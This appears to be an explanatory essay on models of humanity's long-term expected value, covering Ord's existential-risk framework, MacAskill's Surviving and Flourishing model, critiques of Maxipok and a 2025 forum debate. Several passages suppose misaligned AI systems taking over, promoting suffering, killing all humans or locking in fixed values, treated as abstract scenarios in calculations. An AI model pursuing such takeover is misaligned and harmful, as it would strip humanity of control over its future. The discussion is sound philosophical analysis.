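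Critics also argue that a good future may be harder to create than a bad one. Many people value a combination of things, such as happiness, freedom, knowledge and real relationships, and would count a universe of isolated, drugged minds as a failure. But suffering is bad by itself. If only a narrow range of futures has everything people care about, those who try to create a good future will often fail. This objection is much weaker against views on which simple pleasure is valuable too.

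Modest changes in assumptions can determine whether the total is positive or negative. To judge whether humanity would relieve more suffering elsewhere in the universe than it caused, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assumed that our descendants would spend 40 times as much on doing good as on doing harm. If that ratio is lowered to 10 and the rest of their estimate is kept, the balance becomes negative. Little evidence supports either ratio.

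In *Charting the precipice*, Bernard (2023) lists what an enormously valuable future would require. People's lives would have to be good on average, and the lives of animals and digital minds would have to be not too bad. He doesn't put a probability on any of these conditions. He notes that an AI could serve its owners faithfully and still create unhappy digital slaves, if that were the best way to give the owners what they wanted.

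In an online debate, *Discussion Thread* (2025), the commenter zdgroff judged the future positive if civilisation survives, "but not robustly so". The main reason was the theoretical argument that spreading happiness through space should be little harder than just spreading, whereas the historical record is ambiguous. This seems about as much confidence as the arguments can support. The preferences argument favours a net positive future if happiness and suffering count equally, but it doesn't justify a ratio high enough to ignore the bad futures.

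### Is the worst as bad as the best is good?

On a symmetrical scale, the worst possible future is as bad as the best possible future is good. This doesn't limit W to −100 in the example, because the flourishing future there is good but not the best possible. If the best possible future were worth 10,000, W could be as low as −10,000. A forecaster who accepts the symmetry could still expect humanity to fall far short of the best futures and assign a small probability to a future close to the worst.

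Animals' experience may be a poor guide to how good or bad experience can get. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that evolution could have made suffering much more intense than pleasure. But designed digital minds wouldn't inherit that imbalance, and their designers might make their best experiences as intense as their worst.

*Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, a reply to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, asks whether a person would accept the worst conceivable torture in exchange for any amount of happiness, of any duration. Someone who refuses, and trusts that refusal, can't give the tyranny a finite W on the same scale as the flourishing future. They would have to compare the probabilities of extreme suffering first and consider happiness only to break ties. On this view, even the 0.06 percentage points that the even split adds to the probability of tyranny would make preventing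 extinction bad.

The total view implies that a world with a huge population in constant torment could be better than a world full of people with wonderful lives and no suffering, provided that the first world also contains enough other people with lives barely worth living. Critics find this unacceptable and say that nothing can make up for the torment. But they then have to accept that a tiny risk of extreme suffering outweighs a near-certain wonderful future for everyone else, which many people would find just as hard to believe.

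### Two kinds of misaligned AI

MacAskill contrasts a misaligned AI that promotes suffering with one that promotes something valueless, and which of them takes over can make a large difference to expected value. Suppose that each has a 5 percent chance of taking over, that the first leads to a future worth −1,000, and that the second leads to one worth 0. Shifting one percentage point of probability from the first takeover to the second raises expected value by 10. Preventing one percentage point of valueless takeover, and securing a future worth 100 instead, raises it by only 1.

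A survival curve of humanity's potential would not show the larger gain, since humanity loses its potential in both takeovers and the chance of a takeover stays at 10 percent. Bernard likewise observes that it makes a significant difference whether a misaligned AI leads to widespread suffering or to a universe with no value. Althaus and Gloor recommend work aimed at the worst failures, since avoiding a broad class of terrible outcomes may be easier than getting everything right.

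Whether that work should come first depends on how tractable it is. With these numbers, preventing valueless takeovers would still be the better choice if it were more than ten times as easy per percentage point.

### Ways to repair the model

The simplest repair is to keep the formula with W(t) and allow W to be negative, which requires only one new number and no new curve. In the three-outcome example with the tyranny at −1,000, a catastrophe has a 75% chance of being extinction and a 25% chance of being tyranny, so its average value is −250. The expected value of the future is then 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−250) = 30, which is the correct value.

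But the average holds only while the mix of catastrophes stays the same. By that average, cutting existential risk by one percentage point gains 3.5. Shifting that point from extinction to flourishing gains 1, while shifting it from tyranny to flourishing gains 11, so a funder who used 3.5 for both projects would greatly overvalue the first and undervalue the second. The average also can't represent MacAskill's contrast unless someone recalculates it for every project.

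Giving each kind of catastrophe its own hazard rate and its own W solves this problem. Let h_X(t) be the hazard rate of extinction and h_L(t) that of lock-in, which together make up h(t). The expected value is

EV = ∫₀^∞ S(t)v(t) dt + ∫₀^∞ h_X(t)S(t)W_X(t) dt + ∫₀^∞ h_L(t)S(t)W_L(t) dt,

where W_X and W_L are the values of what follows each catastrophe. We can also draw a rising curve for each one, showing the probability that it has already ended humanity's potential. At any time, these curves and S(t) add up to 1, like the 15, 5 and 80 percent in the example.

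Separate hazards also show what happens when people reduce one risk and leave the other alone. Suppose a year with potential intact is worth 1, the hazard of extinction is 0.003 a year, and that of lock-in is 0.001. Lock-in then comes first 25 percent of the time. Halving the hazard of extinction raises this to 40 percent, because humanity stays exposed to the danger of lock-in for longer. If extinction is worth 0, the expected value of the future is

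(1 + 0.001 × W_L)/(h_X + 0.001).

Halving the hazard of extinction raises the expected value from 125 to 200 if W_L is −500, but lowers it from −250 to −400 if W_L is −2,000.

The extra detail requires an estimate of every hazard and every aftermath, and a rule for events that fit two categories. For instance, if a tyranny eventually dies out, its extinction belongs in W_L and mustn't count again under h_X. Every further distinction, such as between cruel and merely stagnant regimes, adds another pair of estimates.

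A more thorough repair gives up the boundary between life before the catastrophe and life after it. Forecasters would assign a probability pᵢ to each complete trajectory vᵢ(t), including any collapses, tyrannies and recoveries along the way, and calculate

EV = Σᵢ pᵢ ∫ vᵢ(t) dt.

With a full distribution over possible futures, nobody has to decide which events count as existential catastrophes. A future can combine great happiness with terrible suffering, and Greaves's sadist appears as a deep but brief dip. The distribution also shows how much of the expected value comes from a few extreme futures. People who are averse to risk, or who think that no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering, need to know more than the average, so the full distribution would suit them.

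This approach loses nearly all the simplicity that made Ord's model useful. It has no single survival curve to raise and no short formula for comparing an extra percentage point of survival with an enhancement. Forecasters would need far more inputs than even the larger of the two calculators requires, and they would have to guess most of them.

Separate hazards are the best compromise for most comparisons between preventing extinction and preventing tyranny. They need only a few more estimates than Ord's model, and they show when a project against extinction makes lock-in more likely. A single signed W is good enough if a policy reduces the risk of every catastrophe by the same proportion. The full distribution is worth estimating mainly for people who object on ethical grounds to averaging torture and happiness together.

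## Separating how long humanity lasts from how good its future is

Even if extinction and lock-in have separate hazard rates, someone must still decide which events are catastrophes. In the 2023 exchange, MacAskill suggested a framework that avoids this decision. Since V = v̄τ, people could ask separately how long humanity's future will last (τ) and how good it will be on average (v̄). In his book *What We Owe the Future*, he calls increasing τ "ensuring civilisational survival" and raising v̄ "effecting a positive trajectory change". He thinks the term "existential risk" blurs the distinction between these aims.

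MacAskill wanted to separate how long humanity lasts (τ) from how good its future is (v̄) because some plausible views make one much more important than the other. Raising v̄ matters more if the future is likely to be worthless or bad, since prolonging it then gains nothing or does harm. It also matters more if large drops in future population aren't enormously important, or if some other civilisation would put the same resources to similarly good use. Increasing τ matters more if value has a low upper limit that almost any lasting civilisation would reach, or if people who survive will very likely converge on the right values, since survival would then secure nearly all the value available.

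Ord lists the average view among those that favour v̄, but this needs qualifying. If the view adds up the average wellbeing at each moment, a future twice as long is worth twice as much. Duration loses its importance only if the view averages over everyone who will ever live, and Ord's framework can't represent that version.

### Does only average value come in degrees?

MacAskill thought the length of humanity's future was nearly all-or-nothing, since humanity would probably either go extinct within a thousand years or last for billions. The average value of that future, however, could be anywhere from −100 percent, the worst possible, to 100 percent, the best. He therefore argued against concentrating on drastic losses, because that category includes most changes in duration but leaves out many changes in quality.

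Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving, and its future if it survives would be worth 30 percent of the best possible. Raising the value of that future to 33 percent gains 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points of expected value, as much as raising the chance of survival by 8 percentage points. A drop from 33 to 30 percent wouldn't be an existential catastrophe on anyone's definition, but preventing it could be as valuable as preventing a large amount of existential risk.

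The claim about duration holds only for some survival curves. At a constant extinction risk of 0.01 percent a century, humanity's life expectancy is a million years. Humanity then has a 10 percent chance of ending within about 105,000 years and a 10 percent chance of lasting more than 2.3 million, with no gap between short futures and long ones. A gap appears if a brief period of high risk gives way to near-complete safety, the hypothesis that Thorstad doubts. Even then, very long futures differ enormously in length. On Ord's figures, descendants who reached other stars could last at least a thousand times as long as humanity could if it stayed on Earth.

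The argument is more convincing as a claim about what people can do now. They have some idea how to stop a pandemic from ending humanity's future this century, but hardly any idea how to extend that future from a billion years to a trillion.

Even when the two factors are separated, multiplying their averages can give the wrong expected value. Suppose humanity is equally likely to last a million years at a value of 0.1 per year or 1,000 years at a value of 0.9 per year. The average duration is 500,500 years and the average value is 0.5 per year, so multiplying them gives 250,250. The true expected value is the average of 100,000 and 900, or 50,450. Multiplying the averages overstates it by a factor of about five because the longer future is worth less per year.

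### Wrong values that last

Ord called the two-factor model useful but distinguished reducing existential risk from simply increasing τ. He and MacAskill disagreed more about how to classify a future with the wrong values.

Ord had doubted whether many improvements to v̄ would last, because people might have made them later anyway. MacAskill answered that people might never want to make them. In his example, society is controlled either by hedonists, who value pleasure, or by preference-satisfactionists, who value people getting what they want. Even if the hedonists would produce more value, preference-satisfactionists in control would have no reason of their own to switch. We could expect them to switch only if we assumed that people eventually discover the moral truth and act on it.

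Ord replied that he might count permanent control by the preference-satisfactionists as an existential catastrophe, since it would lock in an incorrect moral system. An example that falls outside his definition of existential catastrophe would have to involve a smaller loss, or values that are only partly locked in.

Ord's classification therefore depends on how much value is lost, unlike MacAskill's. Suppose each group is equally likely to take permanent control, and the hedonists' future is worth 100. If the other future is worth 60, a victory for the preference-satisfactionists lowers expected value from 80 to 60. This loss of a quarter isn't an existential catastrophe by Greaves's test, even with the threshold at 50 percent. If their future is worth only 5, expected value falls from 52.5 to 5, a loss of just over 90 percent, which meets even her stricter test. MacAskill would treat both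 as losses of v̄, since humanity lasts equally long. Ord would not count the first as an existential catastrophe and would group the second with extinction.

Shifting one percentage point of probability to the hedonists gains 0.4 in the first case and 0.95 in the second. The gain rises smoothly between them, so the threshold has no special importance for someone deciding what to prevent. The designer of the two calculators made the same objection to any yes-or-no category.

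### Surviving and Flourishing

In August 2025, MacAskill and the research organisation Forethought released a series of essays that developed the argument. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, contrasts avoiding futures of roughly zero value with improving the futures that humanity gets if it avoids them. Forethought's *Better Futures* gives the model as

EV ≈ S × F,

where S, for Surviving, is the probability of getting through this century without such a catastrophe. F, for Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if humanity survives both this century and later ones. MacAskill measures F as a share of the value of the best feasible future. S is a probability and not a length of time, so the model is closer to Ord's way of thinking about risk than V = v̄τ was.

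In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, the post that launched the series, MacAskill (2025) supposes that S, the probability that we survive, is 80 percent, and that F, the expected value of the future if we do, is 10 percent of the best feasible future. The expected value of the future is then 8 percent of the best feasible. Making survival certain would raise this to 10 percent, a gain of 2 points. Making the future perfect if we survive would raise it to 80 percent, a gain of 72 points. He concludes that the problem of non-Flourishing is 36 times as large as the problem of not surviving.

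In general, the ratio of the two gains is

S(1 − F) / [F(1 − S)],

which is greater than 1 whenever S is greater than F. With S at 80 percent and F at 50, it would be 4. With both at 10 percent, it would be 1, so MacAskill accepts that the argument won't move people who think catastrophe is very likely.

The ratio compares solving each problem completely, which nobody can do. In the same example, raising F by one percentage point adds eight times as much value as raising S by one point. Work on Surviving would still be the better choice if a point of S were more than eight times as easy to gain. MacAskill agrees that tractability is the least certain part of his case, and he compares work on better futures to AI safety work a decade ago, which also looked hopeless then.

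MacAskill's 10 percent is an illustration, though he and his co-author Fin Moorhouse argue that F is low. He compares our idea of utopia with Cockaigne, the medieval dream of a land of endless food, sex and youth. Today's rich countries might seem like Cockaigne to medieval peasants, but these countries are far from perfect. Similarly, a future that seems utopian to us might achieve only a small part of what is possible.

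He also thinks people neglect Flourishing more than survival, because they badly want to stay alive and few of them care whether their distant descendants make a subtle moral mistake. He estimates that Americans would together be willing to pay over a trillion dollars to avoid a 0.1 percentage point chance of everyone dying. He therefore argues that existential risk could be high only if there were a major failure of rationality. But willingness to pay reduces the risk only if the money is spent, and Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, didn't find such a failure surprising. Shah pointed out that people spend more on their local sports team than on research into ageing, even though ageing kills nearly everyone who survives other causes of death.

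### Which futures count as not Surviving

In this model, humanity can fail to Survive even if people stay alive. MacAskill counts as a failure anything in the near term that locks humanity into a future of almost no value, including a takeover by a valueless superintelligence that leaves people alive. *Supplement* (MacAskill 2026) calls such a near-total loss of value an "existential catastrophe". *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, by another writer, also counts the permanent collapse of civilisation as a failure to Survive.

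So MacAskill's 80 percent chance of Surviving means much the same as the 80 percent chance of survival he had criticised Ord for. He defines his term, but a reader who sees only the number could easily make the same mistake. In the same post, he cites Metaculus's 4 percent and the superforecasters' 1 percent, both for extinction, alongside Ord's 16 percent for all existential catastrophes. Only Ord's figure covers roughly the same events as a failure to Survive.

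The model also moves some outcomes from one factor to the other. In the 2023 framework, a collapse that left people living for a million years in misery or near-worthless conditions would have counted as a loss of v̄. It now counts as a failure to Survive if the value of that future is close enough to zero.

A vastly negative future doesn't fit well in either factor. The earlier example had an 80 percent chance of a future worth 100, a 15 percent chance of extinction and a 5 percent chance of a tyranny worth −1,000. The tyranny's value isn't close to zero, so by the definition humanity has Survived. S is 85 percent and F is about 35, and their product is the correct expected value of 30. But if extinction replaced the tyranny, S would fall to 80 percent even though expected value would rise from 30 to 80.

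Counting the tyranny as non-survival instead would make S 80 percent and F 100, but their product, 80, would leave out the 50 that the tyranny subtracts. Forethought assumes that F is positive, so that raising S is good. This holds in the example, but it wouldn't if the tyranny were worth less than −1,600.

MacAskill agreed with JackM, a commenter on the launch post, that improving the future is more reliably good than ensuring survival, and said this was partly why he worked on Flourishing. But he and another commenter, Ben West, noted that particular projects to improve the future may be far less reliably good than the goal itself. West's example was giving rights to digital minds, which could protect them from harm but leave humans outnumbered and powerless.

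### Maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome

Under the principle that Bostrom calls Maxipok, people who want to do the most good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a January 2026 paper by MacAskill and Assadi, argues that following this principle can make the future worse.

Their main example is a choice about world government in a scenario where terrorists will soon be able to kill everyone with engineered diseases. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero. It would also permanently reduce diversity and increase authoritarian control, lowering the value of civilisation at every future time by 5 percent. If the future would otherwise be worth 100, its expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Someone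 following maxipok would still choose the government, because the rule includes the gain of 1 from lower risk but not the loss of 5. A survival curve of humanity's potential would also show only the lower risk.

MacAskill and Assadi think Maxipok depends on an assumption they call Dichotomy. Under this assumption, possible futures fall into two clusters, one with almost no value and one with very high value, and nothing people do can produce a future outside them. If differences within each cluster are small, the only way to do much good is to make a future in the good cluster more likely. They trace the idea to Bostrom's remark that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones.

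MacAskill and Assadi argue that a good enough civilisation might not keep improving until it is nearly perfect. An immortal dictator, for example, might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it so as not to change. MacAskill and Assadi also consider an economic argument that very rich people would spend almost everything on doing good, because each person's desire for private luxuries runs out as they get richer, while their desire to do good doesn't. But some selfish desires never run out, such as wanting to be richer than everyone else when everyone else wants the same. People who do spend their money on doing good might also be wrong about what is good, and fill the galaxy with temples to their god.

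Dichotomy could also be true if value had a low upper limit. A hundred billion people living free and wonderful lives in a healthy natural world may seem nearly as good as a future could get. The limit would have to be low enough for most surviving civilisations to approach it, but high enough that the present world hasn't already done so.

A limit on how good the future can be doesn't imply a limit on how bad it can be. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a solar system full of beings in agony, and a machine that would either end it painlessly or make it ten times larger. If ten times as many victims are ten times as bad, using the machine is worthwhile only if the chance of enlarging the system is below 10 percent. There are about 10²² star systems within reach, so the worst possible future could be more than 10²² times as bad as the best one is good. On such a view, even a one in 10²² chance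 of the worst future could outweigh everything good about survival, which would undermine Maxipok.

The last defence is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than almost any other, so that a civilisation which doesn't aim for it achieves practically nothing by comparison. The evidence for this is thin. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But sensations such as brightness rise much more slowly than the physical stimulus, which suggests that pleasure might too. MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between ten years as good as their best experience and a 0.1 percent chance of ten years of the best possible experience, with ten neutral years otherwise. Anyone neutral about risk who prefers the guarantee must think the best possible experience is less than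 a thousand times as good. MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided, since human experience may be a poor guide to what other minds could feel.

Even if the best use is that much better, different groups might divide up space and use their shares differently. If half of space went to groups that made the best use of it, the future could have about half of its possible value. Giving those groups a slightly larger share would improve the future without preventing any existential catastrophe.

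### If only extinction lasts

Another possible defence of Maxipok is that the effects of everything except an existential catastrophe fade in the long run. *Beyond Existential Risk* answers that if even dictatorships fade away, people should maximise the chance that human-originating civilisation survives, which is a narrower goal than Maxipok's. That goal would not include reducing the risk of a permanent dystopia. It also would not include most work on AI alignment, because AI systems that killed every human could carry on the civilisation that humans had started.

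MacAskill and Assadi reject the premise because they think some form of lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. Instead of Maxipok, they would focus on "grand challenges", events in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 percent. The world government easily qualifies, although it isn't an existential catastrophe. The 0.1 percent cutoff is still a threshold, but an event just below it matters much less than one that falls just short of being an existential catastrophe.

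A reader of *Against Maxipok*, the shorter version on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubted that an AI enforcing fixed values would stay the same, because new evidence could change the meaning of the concepts people had used to state its goals. An AI that sometimes acted at random might also eventually let a society escape.

### Is Maxipok meant to be true?

The most substantial reply came from Cotton-Barratt, Ord's co-author on the definition of existential catastrophe. In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, he objects that calling Maxipok false is a "type error", because Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb. A rule of thumb can be useful even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer. He would give up Maxipok only for something that works better in practice. He thinks MacAskill and Assadi show that better actions exist, but not that people who look for them will do better.

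He also proposes a weaker version of Dichotomy, in which most things that could be locked in and move humanity away from the best futures would leave it with less than 10 percent of the value it could otherwise have had. These would then be existential catastrophes themselves, so reducing existential risk would already include preventing them. Ord had said much the same about the preference-satisfactionists.

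The weaker version allows for exceptions such as the world government, so a few counterexamples can't refute it. It depends mainly on how much of the future's value is lost if people's values are slightly wrong. If the best use of resources is thousands of times better than the others, nearly all of that value could be lost, unless different groups share the resources.

But if Cotton-Barratt is right, existential risk may be much higher than most estimates. In MacAskill's example, S is 80 percent and F is 10 percent. If every future in which humanity survives is either perfect or worthless, humanity has an 8 percent chance of a perfect future, so existential risk is 92 percent. Someone who believed this could follow Maxipok and still spend nearly all their effort on what MacAskill calls Flourishing.

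The reader of *Against Maxipok* who doubted that an AI's values would stay fixed also argued that dividing resources could support Dichotomy. If a vast number of groups settled space, their successes and failures would average out, and most surviving futures would be about equally good. With 10,000 equal and independent groups, each with a 50 percent chance of using its share perfectly, the total value would be between 49 and 51 percent of the best possible about 95 percent of the time. But if better moral arguments raised each group's chance to 55 percent, most surviving futures would be worth about 55 percent of the best possible, so survival would be all that mattered only if nobody could influence those chances.

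The same reader doubted that the future could contain vast numbers of people with lives worse than death, because such people would end their lives if they could. The reader acknowledged an exception for suffering that someone creates as a threat. A cruel regime could also prevent its subjects from dying, and digital minds might never have the choice.

There is also a political objection. The United States, China and Russia might agree to avoid ending the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent. If one government set out to improve the far future on its own, the others could think it was seizing control of that future. This is a good reason to cooperate on survival first. It is a weaker objection to delaying lock-in, which MacAskill and Assadi also recommend, because governments can agree to a delay without agreeing on the final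 result.

### The 2025 debate

The Effective Altruism Forum had already put the practical choice to its members during *Existential Choices Debate Week*, from 17 to 23 March 2025. It asked how far they agreed that, "on the margin", working to reduce "the chance of our extinction" is better than "increasing the value of futures where we survive". "On the margin" referred to the next talented person or funder with no preference between the two. The second option covered only improvements made in ways other than reducing extinction risk.

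The organisers used "our" to mean all intelligent life that originated on Earth. An AI takeover that killed every human therefore wouldn't count as extinction if the AI survived, and most work to prevent one would count as increasing the value of the future. In *Discussion Thread*, Cotton-Barratt voted on that basis, while William Kiely ignored the definition because he thought it changed the meaning too much. Toby Tremlett, one of the organisers, then considered counting a takeover by AI that had no moral value as extinction. Cotton-Barratt objected that voters would then have to agree on what has moral value before they could agree on what extinction is.

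The final vote, published in *Best of*, can't settle whether survival or flourishing matters more, because people were answering different questions. Jelle Donders leaned towards disagreeing with the statement because existential risk is much broader than extinction, but would have leaned towards agreeing if it had compared reducing *existential* risk with improving futures in which humanity thrives.

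In the comments, several people who favoured reducing extinction risk thought that improving the future was at least as important but much harder. Nick Laing doubted that work aimed at politics or AI welfare 50 to 100 years from now would have much effect even 20 years from now. On the other side, John Salter expected the future to be bad on average, so that preventing extinction would only multiply the harm. Ozzie Gooen worried that work on flourishing could become a contest for resources, since devoting another 5 percent of the universe to utilitarian aims would leave 5 percent less for everyone else's.

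They also disagreed about how likely extinction was. Greg Colbourn put the chance of extinction within five years above 50 percent without further intervention, while Matthew Barnett considered the extinction of all intelligent life from Earth extremely unlikely for several decades. Someone who agreed with Colbourn could accept all of MacAskill's reasoning about average value and still favour work on preventing extinction.

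jackva, in *jackva's quick takes*, questioned the point of the debate because few projects predictably help with only one side. Promoting democracy, which another participant suggested, might reduce the risk of war and also lead to better institutions in the long run. A funder can support such work without first settling the vote. The choice becomes real when money could go either to defences against an extinction-level pandemic or to legal protection for digital minds, which would do little to prevent extinction.

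### Four cases

The table sorts four outcomes under each scheme. Extinction here means the end of all intelligent life from Earth. In the permanent collapse, people survive but their future has almost no value. The mild lock-in permanently lowers value by 5 percent, and the hellish lock-in gives the future vastly negative value.

| Outcome | Existential catastrophe? | Duration and average value | Surviving and Flourishing | 2025 debate |
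|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Yes | τ ends early | Failure to Survive | Extinction |
| Collapse | Yes | v̄ falls, and τ may too | Failure to Survive | Value of the future |
| Mild lock-in | No | v̄ falls slightly | Lower Flourishing | Value of the future |
| Hellish lock-in | Yes | v̄ is negative, and τ may be long | Survives by definition, but may make F negative | Value of the future |

Of these schemes, only the division into duration and average value makes clear that the hellish future gets worse the longer it lasts.
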